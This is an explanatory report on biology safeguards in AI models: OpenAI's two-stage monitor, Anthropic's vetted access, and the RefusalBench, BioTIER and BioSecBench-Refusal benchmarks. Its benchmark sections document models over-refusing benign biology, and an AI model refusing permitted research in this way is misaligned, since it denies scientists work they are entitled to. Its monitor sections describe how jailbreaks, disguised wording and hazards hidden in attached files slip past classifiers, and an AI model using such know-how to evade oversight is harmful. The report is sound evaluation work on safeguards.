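The August update did little to help professional biologists, whose requests are often dual-use. Anthropic's approach for them is to check who is making the request. At the June launch, it planned to give a small number of researchers access to Fable 5 without the biology and chemistry safeguards.

The plan became the Life Sciences Verification Program. Anthropic now describes it as access to Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with "a refined set of safeguards" that permits more biology, so vetted scientists may still encounter some blocks. In September, R&D World reported that the programme was open only to invited US organisations and that Anthropic had developed it with the US government.

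The public versions have kept their restrictions. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, released on September 1, lists biology among the dual-use fields where extra safeguards block certain tasks. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 followed in November. By then, life scientists could apply to the programme themselves, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

Anthropic's comparison of the two November models suggests that the safeguards had become a small obstacle in at least some scientific work. Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3% on Terminal-Bench-Science, which tests AI agents on research tasks. The models differ only in their safeguards, and Anthropic attributes the gap to tasks on which the safeguards intervened. The gap is not a false-positive rate, because a weaker model may have completed some of the blocked tasks. For protein design, which is close to the work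 Anthropic still restricts, the company published a score only for Mythos 5.2.

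## OpenAI's two-stage biology monitor

OpenAI deployed a broad biology classifier almost a year before Anthropic released Fable 5. The classifier selected conversations for a slower check but could not block anything by itself. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes this design, which was built for a version of ChatGPT that browses websites, runs code and carries out tasks for the user. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that ChatGPT agent could help a novice cause severe biological harm, but as a precaution it assumed it could and added the safeguards planned for such a model.

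### Three categories of biology

OpenAI worked with biosecurity experts on a taxonomy, a set of categories for biological content. The table gives the three most important.

| Category | What it covers | What ordinary users can get |
|---|---|---|
| Weaponisation | Help with making or using biological weapons that is unlikely to have a legitimate use | Nothing |
| High-risk dual-use biology | Help that makes it meaningfully easier to design, modify, grow, stabilise or deploy a self-replicating biological agent | No detailed, practical help |
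| Low-risk dual-use biology | General explanations that would not directly enable laboratory work | Explanations |

The second category can include work on vaccines and medicines, so OpenAI, like Anthropic, treats some blocks on legitimate research as intended behavior.

The taxonomy's categories depend on what an answer would enable someone to do, so a word such as "culture" should not determine the outcome. OpenAI used the taxonomy to train ChatGPT agent to refuse hazardous requests and to build a separate monitor that can block an answer when the model fails to refuse.

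### One question through both stages

Suppose a manager asks ChatGPT agent, "How do we keep our culture alive as the team grows?" The words "culture", "alive" and "grows" would also fit a question about bacteria.

The first stage of the monitor is a fast classifier that checks only whether the text is about biology. If the question scores below the threshold, the check ends. If the classifier flags the question because of those three words, it has made a wrong-sense error, and the question goes to the second stage.

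The second stage is a reasoning model, which works through the problem in writing before deciding which category of the taxonomy, if any, the text belongs to. "Team" suggests a workplace, and advice on running a company fits none of the categories, so the monitor should let the conversation continue. Written reasoning probably helps, as it did for the small model that Zhou and colleagues tested on word senses.

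The monitor also scans the agent's calls to outside tools and its final answer. In this example, the agent might search for articles about management and then recommend regular meetings and careful hiring. Each scan could raise another false alarm, but the answer gives the monitor much more context than the question did. A wrong-sense error blocks the manager only if both stages make it on the same text. Otherwise, it uses some computation and perhaps causes a short delay.

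If a baker asks how to keep a sourdough culture alive, the topic classifier should flag the question, because sourdough is a culture of yeast and bacteria. Any topic error would then come from the second stage. The published definition of high-risk biology could allow one, since "biological agent" usually means a pathogen in biosecurity but could mean any living thing that has an effect. A monitor that used the broader meaning might treat feeding a sourdough starter as growing a self-replicating agent. The full taxonomy is more detailed than the public summary and may well prevent this.

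### The 2025 figures

OpenAI tested the two stages separately.

| | Topic classifier | Reasoning monitor |
|---|---|---|
| What it should flag | All biology | Weaponisation and high-risk dual-use biology |
| Test material | Text resembling ordinary traffic | Deliberately hard examples |
| Source of the labels | Software | Biology experts |
| Recall | 0.960 | 0.838 |
| Precision | 0.737 | 0.647 |

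Precision means something different for each stage. For the topic classifier, it is the share of flagged items that concerned biology, whether hazardous or not. About 26% of the flagged items were therefore labeled as not about biology. This group would include wrong-sense errors like the manager's and other errors, such as flags on subjects close to biology. Some items may also have been mislabeled.

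The classifier's false-positive rate depends on how common biology was in the test material, and OpenAI did not give that share. Suppose 5% of 100,000 conversations concern biology. The classifier would flag 4,800 of those 5,000, and a precision of 0.737 implies about 6,500 flags in all. The other 1,700 or so would be false alarms, or about 1.8% of the 95,000 conversations about other subjects.

These false alarms affect users only if the second stage repeats them. Suppose, again with invented rates, that the reasoning monitor wrongly blocks 1% of the 1,700 conversations about other subjects and 5% of the 4,800 about biology, nearly all of which are harmless. About 17 people would then lose an answer because both stages mistook the subject, and about 240 because the second stage misjudged harmless biology. The real rates could be very different. But a conversation about company culture should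 be much easier to clear than one about an experiment with bacteria, so most blocks are probably topic errors or disputes over dual-use requests.

The reasoning monitor was tested on hard examples, including successful jailbreaks that an earlier version had missed and borderline cases between high-risk and low-risk biology. About 35% of its flags in this set were on content that the experts considered acceptable. This share could be higher or lower in everyday use, because easier cases would reduce it but much rarer hazardous requests would increase it. The hard examples also seem to have tested judgements about risk more than the ability to distinguish between senses of a word.

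### Why the two recalls cannot be multiplied

Multiplying the two recalls gives 0.960 × 0.838 ≈ 0.80. It is tempting to conclude that the monitor catches 80% of hazardous content, but the two figures come from different test sets and measure different things. For a single scan, the correct calculation is

recall of the monitor = (share of hazardous texts that the first stage flags) × (share of those that the second stage also flags)

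OpenAI published neither factor. The 0.960 is the share of all biology that the first stage flags, and most biology is harmless. The first stage may recognise hazardous requests more often, because they contain technical terms, or less often, because the writer has disguised them. The 0.838 comes from examples that OpenAI chose for their difficulty, so it probably understates the second stage's recall on plain requests.

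As an invented example, the two factors might be 0.99 and 0.97 for plainly worded requests, which gives a recall of 96%, and 0.85 and 0.75 for disguised requests, which gives 64%. Both results are compatible with what OpenAI published. Repeated scanning complicates the calculation because the monitor can miss a question and still catch the answer.

### A preference for recall

OpenAI set the topic classifier's threshold to catch at least 95% of biology content. In a footnote to its figures, the company says it prioritized high recall over precision and that the safeguards will sometimes accidentally block safe uses.

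This preference harms users much less at the first stage, where a false alarm mainly means extra computation for OpenAI, than at the second, where the user loses an answer. Anthropic's launch classifier for Fable 5 was similarly broad, but when it flagged a request, a weaker model usually answered instead, so its low precision affected users directly.

OpenAI's account of how an attack would unfold gives a reason to tolerate some misses. The company expects that a person would need to question the model persistently over weeks or months to cause serious harm. If the monitor catches 80% of hazardous requests and each attempt is independent, the chance that five in a row get through is

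0.2⁵ ≈ 0.03%

The attempts are unlikely to be independent, though, because a disguise that works once will often work again. This is why OpenAI pays particular attention to universal jailbreaks.

A false alarm can also affect later answers. OpenAI uses automated systems and human reviewers to find and ban accounts used to seek help with biological weapons. By September 2026, it had trained a model to refuse a wider range of dual-use requests from users it considers potentially high-risk. If earlier false alarms contribute to that assessment, a harmless researcher could get more refusals.

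### Activation classifiers in GPT-5.6

OpenAI describes the same two stages in its system card for the GPT-5.6 models, released in July 2026. The stages now cover chemistry and cybersecurity as well as biology. The second stage is a specially trained reasoning model similar to gpt-oss-safeguard, an open-weight model that OpenAI released for classifying text.

The main addition is a set of classifiers that monitor the model's internal activations, as the probes in Anthropic's cascade do. OpenAI uses them in two ways with two of the three models, Sol and Terra. For higher-risk uses, an activation classifier can pause an answer when the model appears about to produce something harmful. A separate check then decides whether the content is harmful, and the answer resumes or stops. A false alarm by the activation classifier therefore only pauses the answer, unless the second check makes the same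 mistake.

Activation classifiers also help decide whether a conversation concerns a restricted subject. Sol and Terra have both these and an updated version of the older topic classifier, and a flag from any of them sends the text to the reasoning monitor. Luna, the third model, has only the older kind of classifier. Adding a classifier this way can only increase the number of conversations that reach the second stage. If two topic classifiers each wrongly flag 2% of ordinary conversations, together they wrongly flag between 2% and 4%, depending on how much their errors overlap.

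Activations can help a classifier distinguish "culture" in a company from "culture" in a laboratory, although the classifier may learn to ignore the context, as in the toy example with "muscle strain". OpenAI trains and tunes the activation classifiers separately for each model, so two models could treat the same question differently even under one policy.

How OpenAI combines its checks matters as much as how accurate each one is. Suppose two checks with independent errors each flag 2% of harmless requests and miss 10% of hazardous ones.

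| Rule for blocking | Harmless requests blocked | Hazardous requests missed |
|---|---|---|
| Either check can block | 3.96% | 1% |
| Both checks must flag the request | 0.04% | 19% |

OpenAI's two-stage monitor blocks a text only if both the topic classifier and the reasoning monitor flag it, which keeps false alarms down. But the main model can also refuse to answer on its own. OpenAI trains the model's refusals separately from the classifiers so that the two are less likely to miss the same request. They probably also make different false alarms as a result, and users encounter both sets.

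OpenAI's reasoning monitor can completely overrule the topic classifier, whereas in Anthropic's final system the probe's score still counts towards the decision after the second classifier has examined the exchange. OpenAI's monitor should therefore be better at correcting first-stage errors caused by a word's other meaning.

### Error figures since 2025

OpenAI reports recall for the GPT-5.6 monitor, but not precision or a false-positive rate. The two-stage system had a recall of 94.8% for biology overall, 87.7% for users' prompts and 89.7% for the model's answers. These figures are not directly comparable with the 2025 figure of 0.838, because they come from a different set of difficult examples and cover both stages together.

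The overall figure probably counts a conversation as caught if the monitor flags either the prompt or the answer. If so, and if the two kinds of miss were independent, the monitor would have missed only

0.123 × 0.103 ≈ 1.3%

of the conversations. It missed 5.2%, which suggests that a conversation with a deceptive prompt often has an answer that is hard to classify too. Seeing the answer helps, but less than the separate figures might suggest.

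OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) describes the same two stages and activation classifiers. OpenAI found that the reasoning monitor performed about as well as it had for GPT-5.5, and had found the same for GPT-5.6. Two smaller models released later that month, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, use the GPT-5.6 safeguards.

OpenAI publishes a measure of over-refusal only for the models without the monitor. The table combines figures from the two cards. "Severe" and "dual-use" are OpenAI's names for two groups of hazardous test prompts, and the benign prompts involve advanced but low-risk biology.

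| Model | Benign prompts refused | Unsafe answers, dual-use prompts | Unsafe answers, severe prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 15.2% | 7.9% | 10.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 30.4% | 4.5% | 3.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 8.3% | 7.4% | 4.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.1% | 8.9% | 5.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2.2% | 3.0% | 0.2% |

Between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI greatly reduced over-refusal but accepted more unsafe answers. GPT-6 Astra did better than GPT-5.5 on all three measures, so the trade-off is not fixed. OpenAI had improved the training on cases near the boundary, where earlier models refused too much or too little. The small rise in over-refusal from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra may not mean much, since it would be a difference of about one prompt in a set of 100.

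These results don't show how often the monitor blocks harmless biology, because the model and the monitor can behave very differently. In SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), an early version of a newer model rarely refused one kind of hazardous request when OpenAI had switched off the biology classifiers. Every version with full safeguards refused those requests.

The GPT-6 Astra card also quotes results from an outside test, SecureBio's BioTIER. With its safeguards, the model allowed 95.3% of benign requests, down from 99% for GPT-5.6 Sol, while refusing more of the requests it was meant to refuse. The test counts refusals by the model as well as blocks, so we cannot tell how many of the false alarms came from the monitor.

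### GPT-Rosalind and vetted access

Even a better monitor cannot tell legitimate dual-use requests from harmful ones by their text alone, so OpenAI has also widened what some customers may ask. When it launched ChatGPT agent, it was already planning a programme to give vetted users detailed answers to dual-use questions while still blocking help with weapons. The current version, Trusted Access for Biology Research, lets approved organisations use OpenAI's main models with fewer restrictions.

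According to the *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026), OpenAI trained GPT-Rosalind-5.5, a version of GPT-5.5, on additional life-science data and trained it not to refuse sophisticated biology questions. The model should still refuse malicious requests that would meaningfully help someone make a biological weapon. OpenAI does not use automated monitors to block the model's answers in real time.

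| | General access | Trusted Access for Biology Research | GPT-Rosalind-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk dual-use help | Restricted | Allowed within an approved scope | Allowed for approved customers |
| Help with weapons | Prohibited | Prohibited | Prohibited |
| Automated blocking in real time | Yes | Yes, with fewer restrictions | No |

Most of the checking for GPT-Rosalind-5.5 happens before a customer gets access. OpenAI reviews an organisation's mission, intended use, safety oversight and ability to control access. Applicants outside government also go through business verification and compliance screening, much like the customer checks at DNA companies. An approved organisation must limit the model to authorised staff who need it.

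OpenAI continues to monitor use after approving a customer. Automated classifiers still provide some of the evidence, and specialists may review activity that seems risky or inconsistent with the approved purpose. OpenAI can then ask the customer for information, restrict access or withdraw it. A false alarm at this stage may create work for a reviewer, but it doesn't interrupt an experiment. But if the model gives a hazardous answer instead of refusing, the answer will reach the user, and OpenAI can act only later. The arrangement therefore depends heavily on the vetting and on each customer's control of its own staff.

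OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), published in October for the successor model, again includes access based on trust among the safeguards.

Vetting provides information that a dual-use request lacks, such as whether the person asking how to grow a virus works for a vaccine laboratory. It does not help a classifier distinguish between the senses of "culture". Approved users of GPT-Rosalind-5.5 avoid real-time blocks caused by misread words only because OpenAI has removed that kind of blocking for them. The manager asking about company culture would have no reason to apply to a programme for biology researchers, and still depends on the public monitor to classify the question correctly.

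## RefusalBench and BioTIER: biology requests at graded levels of risk

Anthropic and OpenAI test their safeguards on different material, so their published figures can't be used to compare how well their systems distinguish hazardous biology from harmless biology. Two benchmarks from 2026, RefusalBench and BioTIER, give the same requests to models from many companies. Both include harmless requests as well as hazardous ones, because a system could refuse most hazardous requests either by recognising danger or by refusing biology in general.

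Both count blocks by a classifier as refusals. Neither isolates wrong-sense errors, because the prompts use biological words in their biological sense.

### How RefusalBench keeps the task constant

Weidener and colleagues arranged RefusalBench's 141 prompts in 47 sets of three. The prompts in a set share the same task and differ only in the risk level of the target protein. In one set, the task is to design a small protein that binds tightly to a target.

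| Level | How the team chose targets | Target in this set |
|---|---|---|
| Benign | Human proteins with no biosecurity flag | EGFR, a receptor on human cells |
| Borderline | Proteins from organisms that require a biosafety level 3 laboratory or that the World Health Organization lists as priority pathogens | A protein from the tuberculosis bacterium |
| Dual-use | Known toxins, and proteins from organisms that require the highest containment or are on the US list of "select agents" | A toxin from *Staphylococcus aureus* |

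If a model refuses only the dual-use version, the target probably caused the refusal, but if it refuses all three versions, the cause is probably protein design itself.

This reasoning fails if something other than risk reveals the level. The team therefore checked that prompts at the three levels had similar lengths and that no technical keyword appeared at only one level. The keyword check has limits, though, because the sample dual-use prompt describes its target as a toxin and a select agent, and a system could get it right just by reacting to that label.

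Five of the sets are control tasks that ask for programs to process biological data. The team expected almost no refusals of these and planned to treat any refusal as a sign of sensitivity to biology in general. GPT-5.5 refused 97% of them across the three levels, compared with 57% of the prompts about predicting a protein's structure. The four Claude models refused 27% of the benign control prompts. These refusals look like clear topic errors.

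A separate set of 15 prompts tests whether a model refuses when it clearly should. Each prompt has an openly harmful aim, asks for practical instructions and has no medical or defensive purpose. The team keeps the texts private. It expected a well-calibrated model to refuse at least 95% of attempts, and 8 of the 19 models did. Three others refused only 1 attempt in 75, so their near-zero refusal rates on benign prompts are not evidence of good judgement.

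### Refusal rates and discrimination

The team ran every prompt five times on each model, with a short system prompt that presented the model as a research assistant. The abstract reports refusal rates from 0.1% to 94.6%, while a sentence in the results gives 0.6% to 94.9%. The model-by-model results support the abstract's figures. The paper defines refusal in two ways, one that includes off-topic or empty answers and one that includes indirect refusals, which may explain the mismatch.

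Kimi K2.6 refused the most prompts and Grok 4.20 the seventh most, but Grok was much better at separating the risk levels. The table gives Youden's J twice, first treating the dual-use prompts as the ones to refuse and then the 15 openly harmful prompts.

| Model | Benign refused | Dual-use refused | J, dual-use | Openly harmful refused | J, openly harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 81.7% | 0.79 | 100% | 0.97 |
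| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32.3% | 100% | 0.68 | 100% | 0.68 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33.3% | 100% | 0.67 | 100% | 0.67 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 4.3% | 42.1% | 0.38 | 10.7% | 0.06 |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.9% | 87.7% | 0.30 | 100% | 0.42 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 100% | 0.23 | 100% | 0.23 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.8% | 17.0% | 0.13 | 96.0% | 0.92 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5% | 95.3% | 0.04 | 100% | 0.09 |

Claude Opus 4.5 scored the same as Opus 4.6 on both versions of J, to two decimal places. The other ten models had a J below 0.09 on the dual-use version because they rarely refused. DeepSeek R1's J was slightly negative because it refused one of 235 benign attempts and no dual-use attempts.

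Gemini's two scores are far apart because it refused openly harmful requests but answered most dual-use ones. Which score is fairer depends on whether a public model should answer a dual-use request with a plausible research purpose. On 64% of the dual-use attempts, Gemini gave only a partial answer, with caveats or missing steps. The team did not assess whether the missing steps were the dangerous ones.

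GPT-5.4 Mini appears to refuse dual-use requests more often than openly harmful ones, but part of the difference may come from how refusals were counted. Three language models judged the answers to dual-use requests, while a program searched the answers to openly harmful ones for refusal phrases. About a third of GPT-5.4 Mini's dual-use refusals were indirect, and a phrase search can miss indirect refusals.

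### The provider effect

The Claude models refused 43.8% of benign attempts, compared with 12.9% for the other companies' models. After adjusting for task and risk level, Weidener and colleagues estimated an odds ratio of 21. The odds of a refusal are p / (1 − p), where p is its probability. If another company's model had a 10% chance of refusing a prompt, the estimate would imply, for a Claude model,

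odds = 21 × (0.1 / 0.9) ≈ 2.3, so p ≈ 70%

The 95% confidence interval is 15 to 30 if the analysis accounts only for similarities between answers to the same prompt. It is 6 to 78 if the analysis also accounts for the small number of models compared, four Claude models and 14 others. The wider interval better reflects the uncertainty, and it still implies a large difference.

Much of the effect probably comes from classifiers. The team tried four other system-prompt conditions on a subset of 36 prompts. Overall refusal rates varied by less than 7 percentage points for two Claude models and by 27 to 87 points for three models from other companies. The larger variation came mostly from one system prompt with an instruction to refuse when in doubt. Nearly all the Claude refusals in this test were notices that content had been filtered. Sonnet 4.6 refused benign prompts more often when the system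 prompt described the user as a credentialed researcher.

Refusal rates depended on the task as well as the target. The Claude models refused 10% of benign prompts about predicting a protein's structure and 84% of those about designing an enzyme. All the targets were human proteins, so a filter that checked only for pathogen names would not produce this pattern. Weidener and colleagues suggest that the safeguards respond to how directly someone could use the result. But different tasks also involve different technical words, and the team did not test paraphrases, so it could not rule out that the safeguards were reacting to keywords.

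### More refusals without better detection

Claude Opus 4.6 refused 33.3% of benign prompts, and Opus 4.7 refused 76.6%. Both models refused every dual-use attempt, so the increase in benign refusals lowered J from 0.67 to 0.23. Opus 4.7 refused 23 prompts that Opus 4.6 had usually answered, 21 of them benign, and answered none that Opus 4.6 had usually refused.

Weidener and colleagues call this a regression in calibration. However, Opus 4.6 already refused 100% of the dual-use prompts, so RefusalBench could not show an improvement. The stricter safeguards might have caught other hazardous requests that Opus 4.6 missed. BioTIER can test this, because Opus 4.6 did not refuse all of BioTIER's hazardous prompts.

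### BioTIER's three sets

BioTIER comes from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio. Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026), in *BioTIER*, describe 542 prompts that 15 specialists with doctorates wrote by hand. Every prompt went through three rounds of expert review. The prompts fall into three sets:

- 249 concern catastrophic risks, and the team thinks models should refuse them for nearly everyone.
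- 149 concern dual-use biomedical research, which the team would open to verified researchers but not to the public.
- 144 are benign, and models should always answer them.

The two hazardous sets make up the refusal test. Their prompts vary in length, tone and directness, so that a model cannot do well just by detecting words such as "dangerous". The team ran each prompt ten times. It counted a block by the provider as a refusal and used three language models to judge the remaining responses. A substantive response with warnings counted as an answer, and generic information in place of what the user wanted counted as a refusal.

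Across 52 models, refusal rates for hazardous prompts ranged from 5.6% to 96.4%. Most models answered more than 98% of benign prompts. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered the fewest, 76.3%, which SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* gives as 75%. The same model also refused the largest share of hazardous prompts.

BioTIER supports the criticism of Opus 4.7. That model refused 95.5% of hazardous prompts, only 1.4 points more than Opus 4.6, and answered 78.7% of benign ones, while the other strict Claude models answered between 86.3% and 89.4%. Opus 4.8 improved somewhat. It refused 94.9% of BioTIER's hazardous prompts and 57% of benign prompts on the RefusalBench leaderboard, where Weidener and colleagues add newer models. Opus 4.7's benign refusal rate on RefusalBench was 77%, but two of the three judges had since changed, so the comparison is approximate.

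### Errors near the boundary

Sixty of the benign prompts are harmless questions close to a dangerous subject, such as how pathogens evolve or how biosafety rules work. One asks how to tell antibodies produced by a vaccine from those produced by an infection. The other 84 cover ordinary topics in biology, such as cell biology and biochemistry. In the table, which is calculated from the published counts, a prompt counts as wrongly refused if the model refused it in at least seven of ten runs.

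| Model | Wrongly refused near the boundary | Wrongly refused in ordinary biology |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23 of 60 (38%) | 10 of 84 (12%) |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 21 of 60 (35%) | 7 of 84 (8%) |

Between 70% and 75% of the wrong refusals were therefore near the boundary. SecureBio concludes that these models misjudge borderline requests rather than block biology as a whole. This is fair, but refusing around one in ten questions about ordinary biology would still be a nuisance for a student or a laboratory. The table covers only the two models with the lowest benign scores.

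A single theme, which the team does not identify, accounted for over 40% of the hazardous prompts that the four strictest models usually answered. Such clustering suggests gaps in how developers define hazardous biology, and moving a threshold would be a poor way to close them.

### Gemini 3.1 Pro before and after

Marshall and colleagues tested four models in May 2026 and again on July 2, with the same prompts and grading.

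| Model | Hazardous prompts refused, May | Hazardous prompts refused, July |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94.9% | 95.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45.5% | 73.5% |
| Grok 4.20 | 80.2% | 68.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 67.2% | 52.3% |

SecureBio describes Gemini's change as an increase of almost 30%. The exact figure is 28 percentage points, a relative increase of about 62%. No model's score on benign prompts moved by more than about 2 points, so Gemini's J rose by between 0.26 and 0.30.

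The share of Gemini's refusals that came from the API rose from none in May to nearly all by July. Marshall and colleagues attribute the improvement to safeguards that Google added after releasing the model. They had no unchanged copy of the old system to compare with the new one, so Google could have changed something else too. But a drift in the grading is unlikely to explain the improvement, because Opus 4.8's results stayed level while those of GPT-5.5 and Grok got worse. The switch to API refusals is also consistent with Google adding a new classifier.

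This is the clearest published example of a deployed biology safeguard that caught many more hazardous requests with little measurable effect on benign ones. If the new safeguard had flagged requests for their biological language alone, Gemini's benign score should have fallen sharply, especially on prompts near the boundary.

The result has three important limits. Gemini refused few hazardous prompts at first, so many of those it had yet to refuse may have been easy to recognise. In July it still answered about a quarter of the hazardous prompts. No one has shown that it could match Claude's 95% refusal rate on those prompts without refusing more benign ones. Opus 4.8, which refused hazardous prompts at that rate, also refused more than a tenth of the benign prompts.

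The benign set is also small. A shift of 2 points corresponds to about three prompts out of 144. Even with no false alarms at all, the formula from *BioFirewall* would allow a true rate of up to 2.1% on similar questions:

1 − 0.05^(1/144) ≈ 2.1%

The test therefore rules out heavy over-blocking of this kind of biology, but it cannot detect a smaller increase that would still matter to a busy laboratory.

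Finally, the benign score excludes dual-use research. The 149 dual-use prompts are among those that models should refuse, so if a legitimate virologist lost access in July, the results show that loss as an improvement. RefusalBench could show whether protein designers were affected, but its figures for Gemini date from May.

GPT-5.5 and Grok changed in the opposite way. They refused fewer hazardous requests but answered hardly any more benign ones, where they had little room to improve because both already answered more than 95%.

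### Later BioTIER results

SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* found that OpenAI's next model, with its safeguards on, refused 66% of high-risk prompts and answered 99% of safe ones. These results date from after the model's limited release in June. GPT-6 Astra, as noted earlier, refused a larger share of both kinds of prompt.

In November, the AI company Reflection ran BioTIER on 13 open-weight models, including its own new model, Beam. According to Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Beam refused 64.6% of hazardous prompts and answered 97.2% of benign ones. Muse Glimmer refused 77.1% of the hazardous prompts, GPT-OSS-120B refused 61.3%, and the others refused at most 35.9%. Every model except Beam answered at least 97.7% of the benign prompts. Training a model to refuse can therefore balance refusing hazardous prompts with answering benign ones fairly well,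 even without an external classifier, although users can undo that training.

GPT-OSS-120B refused 47.1% of the hazardous prompts in SecureBio's test and 61.3% in Reflection's, although both used the March version of BioTIER. Anyone can download this model, so a later update by the provider probably doesn't explain the difference. Reflection used three runs instead of ten and a different panel of judges, which included GPT-OSS-120B itself. A gap of 14 points between two teams' results may therefore come as much from how they tested as from the models' safeguards. Gemini's before-and-after result avoids this problem because one team used the same grading both times.

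### How common is over-refusal?

Marshall and colleagues describe over-refusal as a problem for a minority of models. RefusalBench's results are similar overall, since 13 of its 19 models refused 6% or less of the benign prompts. The findings differ on a few leading models, which refused most benign requests in RefusalBench's best-known result.

| Model | Benign refused, RefusalBench | Benign refused, BioTIER |
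|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5% | About 2% or less |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 21.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.9% | About 2% or less |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32.3% | 23.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.8% | About 2% or less |

Both teams tested GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 in May 2026, so the test dates explain little of this difference. The rules for counting refusals don't explain it either, because both teams counted answers that avoided the question as refusals.

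System prompts probably have little effect on Claude's refusals, but they could matter more for some other models. Opus 4.7 refused at least 83% of the benign prompts in the 36-prompt subset under every system prompt that Weidener and colleagues tried, and with no system prompt. They did not repeat the test with GPT-5.5 or Kimi.

Differences between the prompts most likely explain the results for Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. Most of RefusalBench's prompts ask for detailed help with protein design or related laboratory work, and the benign versions have the same structure as the dual-use ones. BioTIER's benign prompts are mostly shorter and more conceptual. Only six concern protein engineering. Sonnet 4.6 usually refused three of those and Opus 4.7 two, a higher share than for ordinary biology as a whole. This fits the explanation, although six prompts is a very small sample.

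The word "benign" also means something different in each benchmark. In RefusalBench it describes the target, whereas BioTIER's specialists judged each request as a whole. A developer may worry about the method even when the target is benign, because someone who can design a binder for a human receptor could apply the same skill to other targets. Anthropic restricted molecular design in Fable 5, and might consider some refusals of RefusalBench's benign prompts correct.

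Kimi's results are harder to reconcile. It refused nearly everything in RefusalBench but less than 30% of BioTIER's hazardous prompts in June. Differences between the prompts seem unlikely to explain the whole gap. Weidener and colleagues reached some models through an intermediary service that can filter content itself, so the high refusal rate in RefusalBench may not reflect Kimi's own behaviour.

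A model's false-alarm rate depends heavily on the kind of work it is used for. Opus 4.8, the comparison model in the independent test of Fable 5, answered all 120 textbook questions in that test but refused 57% of RefusalBench's benign prompts. A biology student and a protein engineer could therefore reach opposite conclusions about its safeguards.

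## BioSecBench-Refusal: deployed systems and open guard models on the same tasks

In RefusalBench and BioTIER, the request itself contains what a system needs to judge it. Scientists working with an AI agent often send a short instruction and some data files, and any hazard may be in the files rather than the instruction. Wintermute and colleagues designed BioSecBench-Refusal, published in July 2026, to test agents in this situation. Nearly all the commercial systems they tested refused legitimate research more often than hazardous work. BioTIER's results are more encouraging, and SecureBio concluded from them that a model can improve safety without over-refusing.

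### Routine tasks and hidden hazards

LatchBio, a company that tests AI models for biological risk, built BioSecBench-Refusal with American Wetware. According to LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology*, 14 experts wrote the benchmark's 107 tasks. Of these, 61 are routine tasks taken from analyses in published papers. The other 46 are fictional scenarios that look like ordinary research but have a biosecurity hazard in the attached data.

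BioSecBench-Refusal tested 16 configurations, each combining a model with a harness, the software that lets it open files and run programs. Refusal rates ranged from 7% to 74% on the routine tasks and from 1% to 62% on the hazardous ones. Claude Opus models had the highest rates on both. In nearly every configuration, the rate was higher on the routine tasks, so Youden's J was negative.

The provider's filter for GPT-5.5 blocked 40% of the routine tasks, and the model itself declined another 4%, so more than nine in ten of the refusals a biologist would have seen came from the filter.

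Nearly all of these refusals must be topic errors or disagreements over dual-use work, because the routine tasks use alarming words such as "pathogen" in their biological sense.

### Did surface text cause the refusals?

Wintermute and colleagues found a correlation of 0.91 between the two refusal rates across the 16 configurations. They conclude that the surface text of the request explains both rates. The routine tasks are full of alarming terms, and the hazardous ones still contain technical language that a filter might recognise.

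The correlation fits this explanation but is weak evidence for it, because it shows that some systems are stricter overall without showing what they are strict about. If three systems ignored the text and refused a random 10%, 30% and 60% of all tasks, their two refusal rates would also rise together, even though no word had any influence. Refusals of toxic and safe prompts rose together in OR-Bench too. The 16 points are also not fully independent, because some configurations run the same model behind the same filter.

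The gap between the two rates is more informative, because random refusals would not produce one. Something that sets off the filters must be more common in the routine tasks. Alarming words are an obvious candidate. The experts deliberately kept blatant ones out of the hazardous tasks, so the gap results partly from how they wrote the test. A filter that interpreted every sentence correctly could make the same mistakes if it ran before the agent opened the files, because the hazardous requests look harmless without them.

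The gap widened from biosafety level 1, which covers microbes that rarely cause disease, to level 3, which covers serious pathogens. The benchmark has too few level 4 tasks to extend the comparison. The names of dangerous organisms could explain the widening, but so could a deliberate policy of caution about those organisms. Only a test that changed the words but kept the task the same could distinguish the two explanations.

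### Six open guard models

Outsiders cannot see which part of a commercial system blocked a request, so in August 2026 LatchBio tested six guard models. These are open-weight classifiers that developers can download and place in front of a language model. *Open Source Classifiers Do Not Stop AI Bioweapon Generation* reports the results.

The test used 33 of the hazardous tasks and 40 of the routine ones. Guard models cannot open files, so LatchBio pasted the relevant data into the text to keep a guard from missing a hazard because it lacked the data. Each guard classified every task three times, and the majority classification counted as its result. Two of the guards accept a written policy, and LatchBio gave them one about biosecurity. The other four used their own categories of harm.

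The table shows the four guards for which LatchBio gives figures on both kinds of task. Some counts are calculated from LatchBio's percentages.

| Guard model | Hazardous tasks caught | Routine tasks refused | Youden's J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 (Meta) | 25 of 33 (76%) | 22 of 40 (55%) | 0.21 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard (OpenAI) | 8 of 33 (24%) | 11 of 40 (28%) | −0.03 |
| Nemotron (NVIDIA) | 3 of 33 (9%) | 5 of 40 (12%) | −0.03 |
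| Shieldstral (Mistral), strictest threshold reported | 24% | More than half | Below −0.25 |

Qwen3Guard refused 14 of the routine tasks and WildGuard refused 11.

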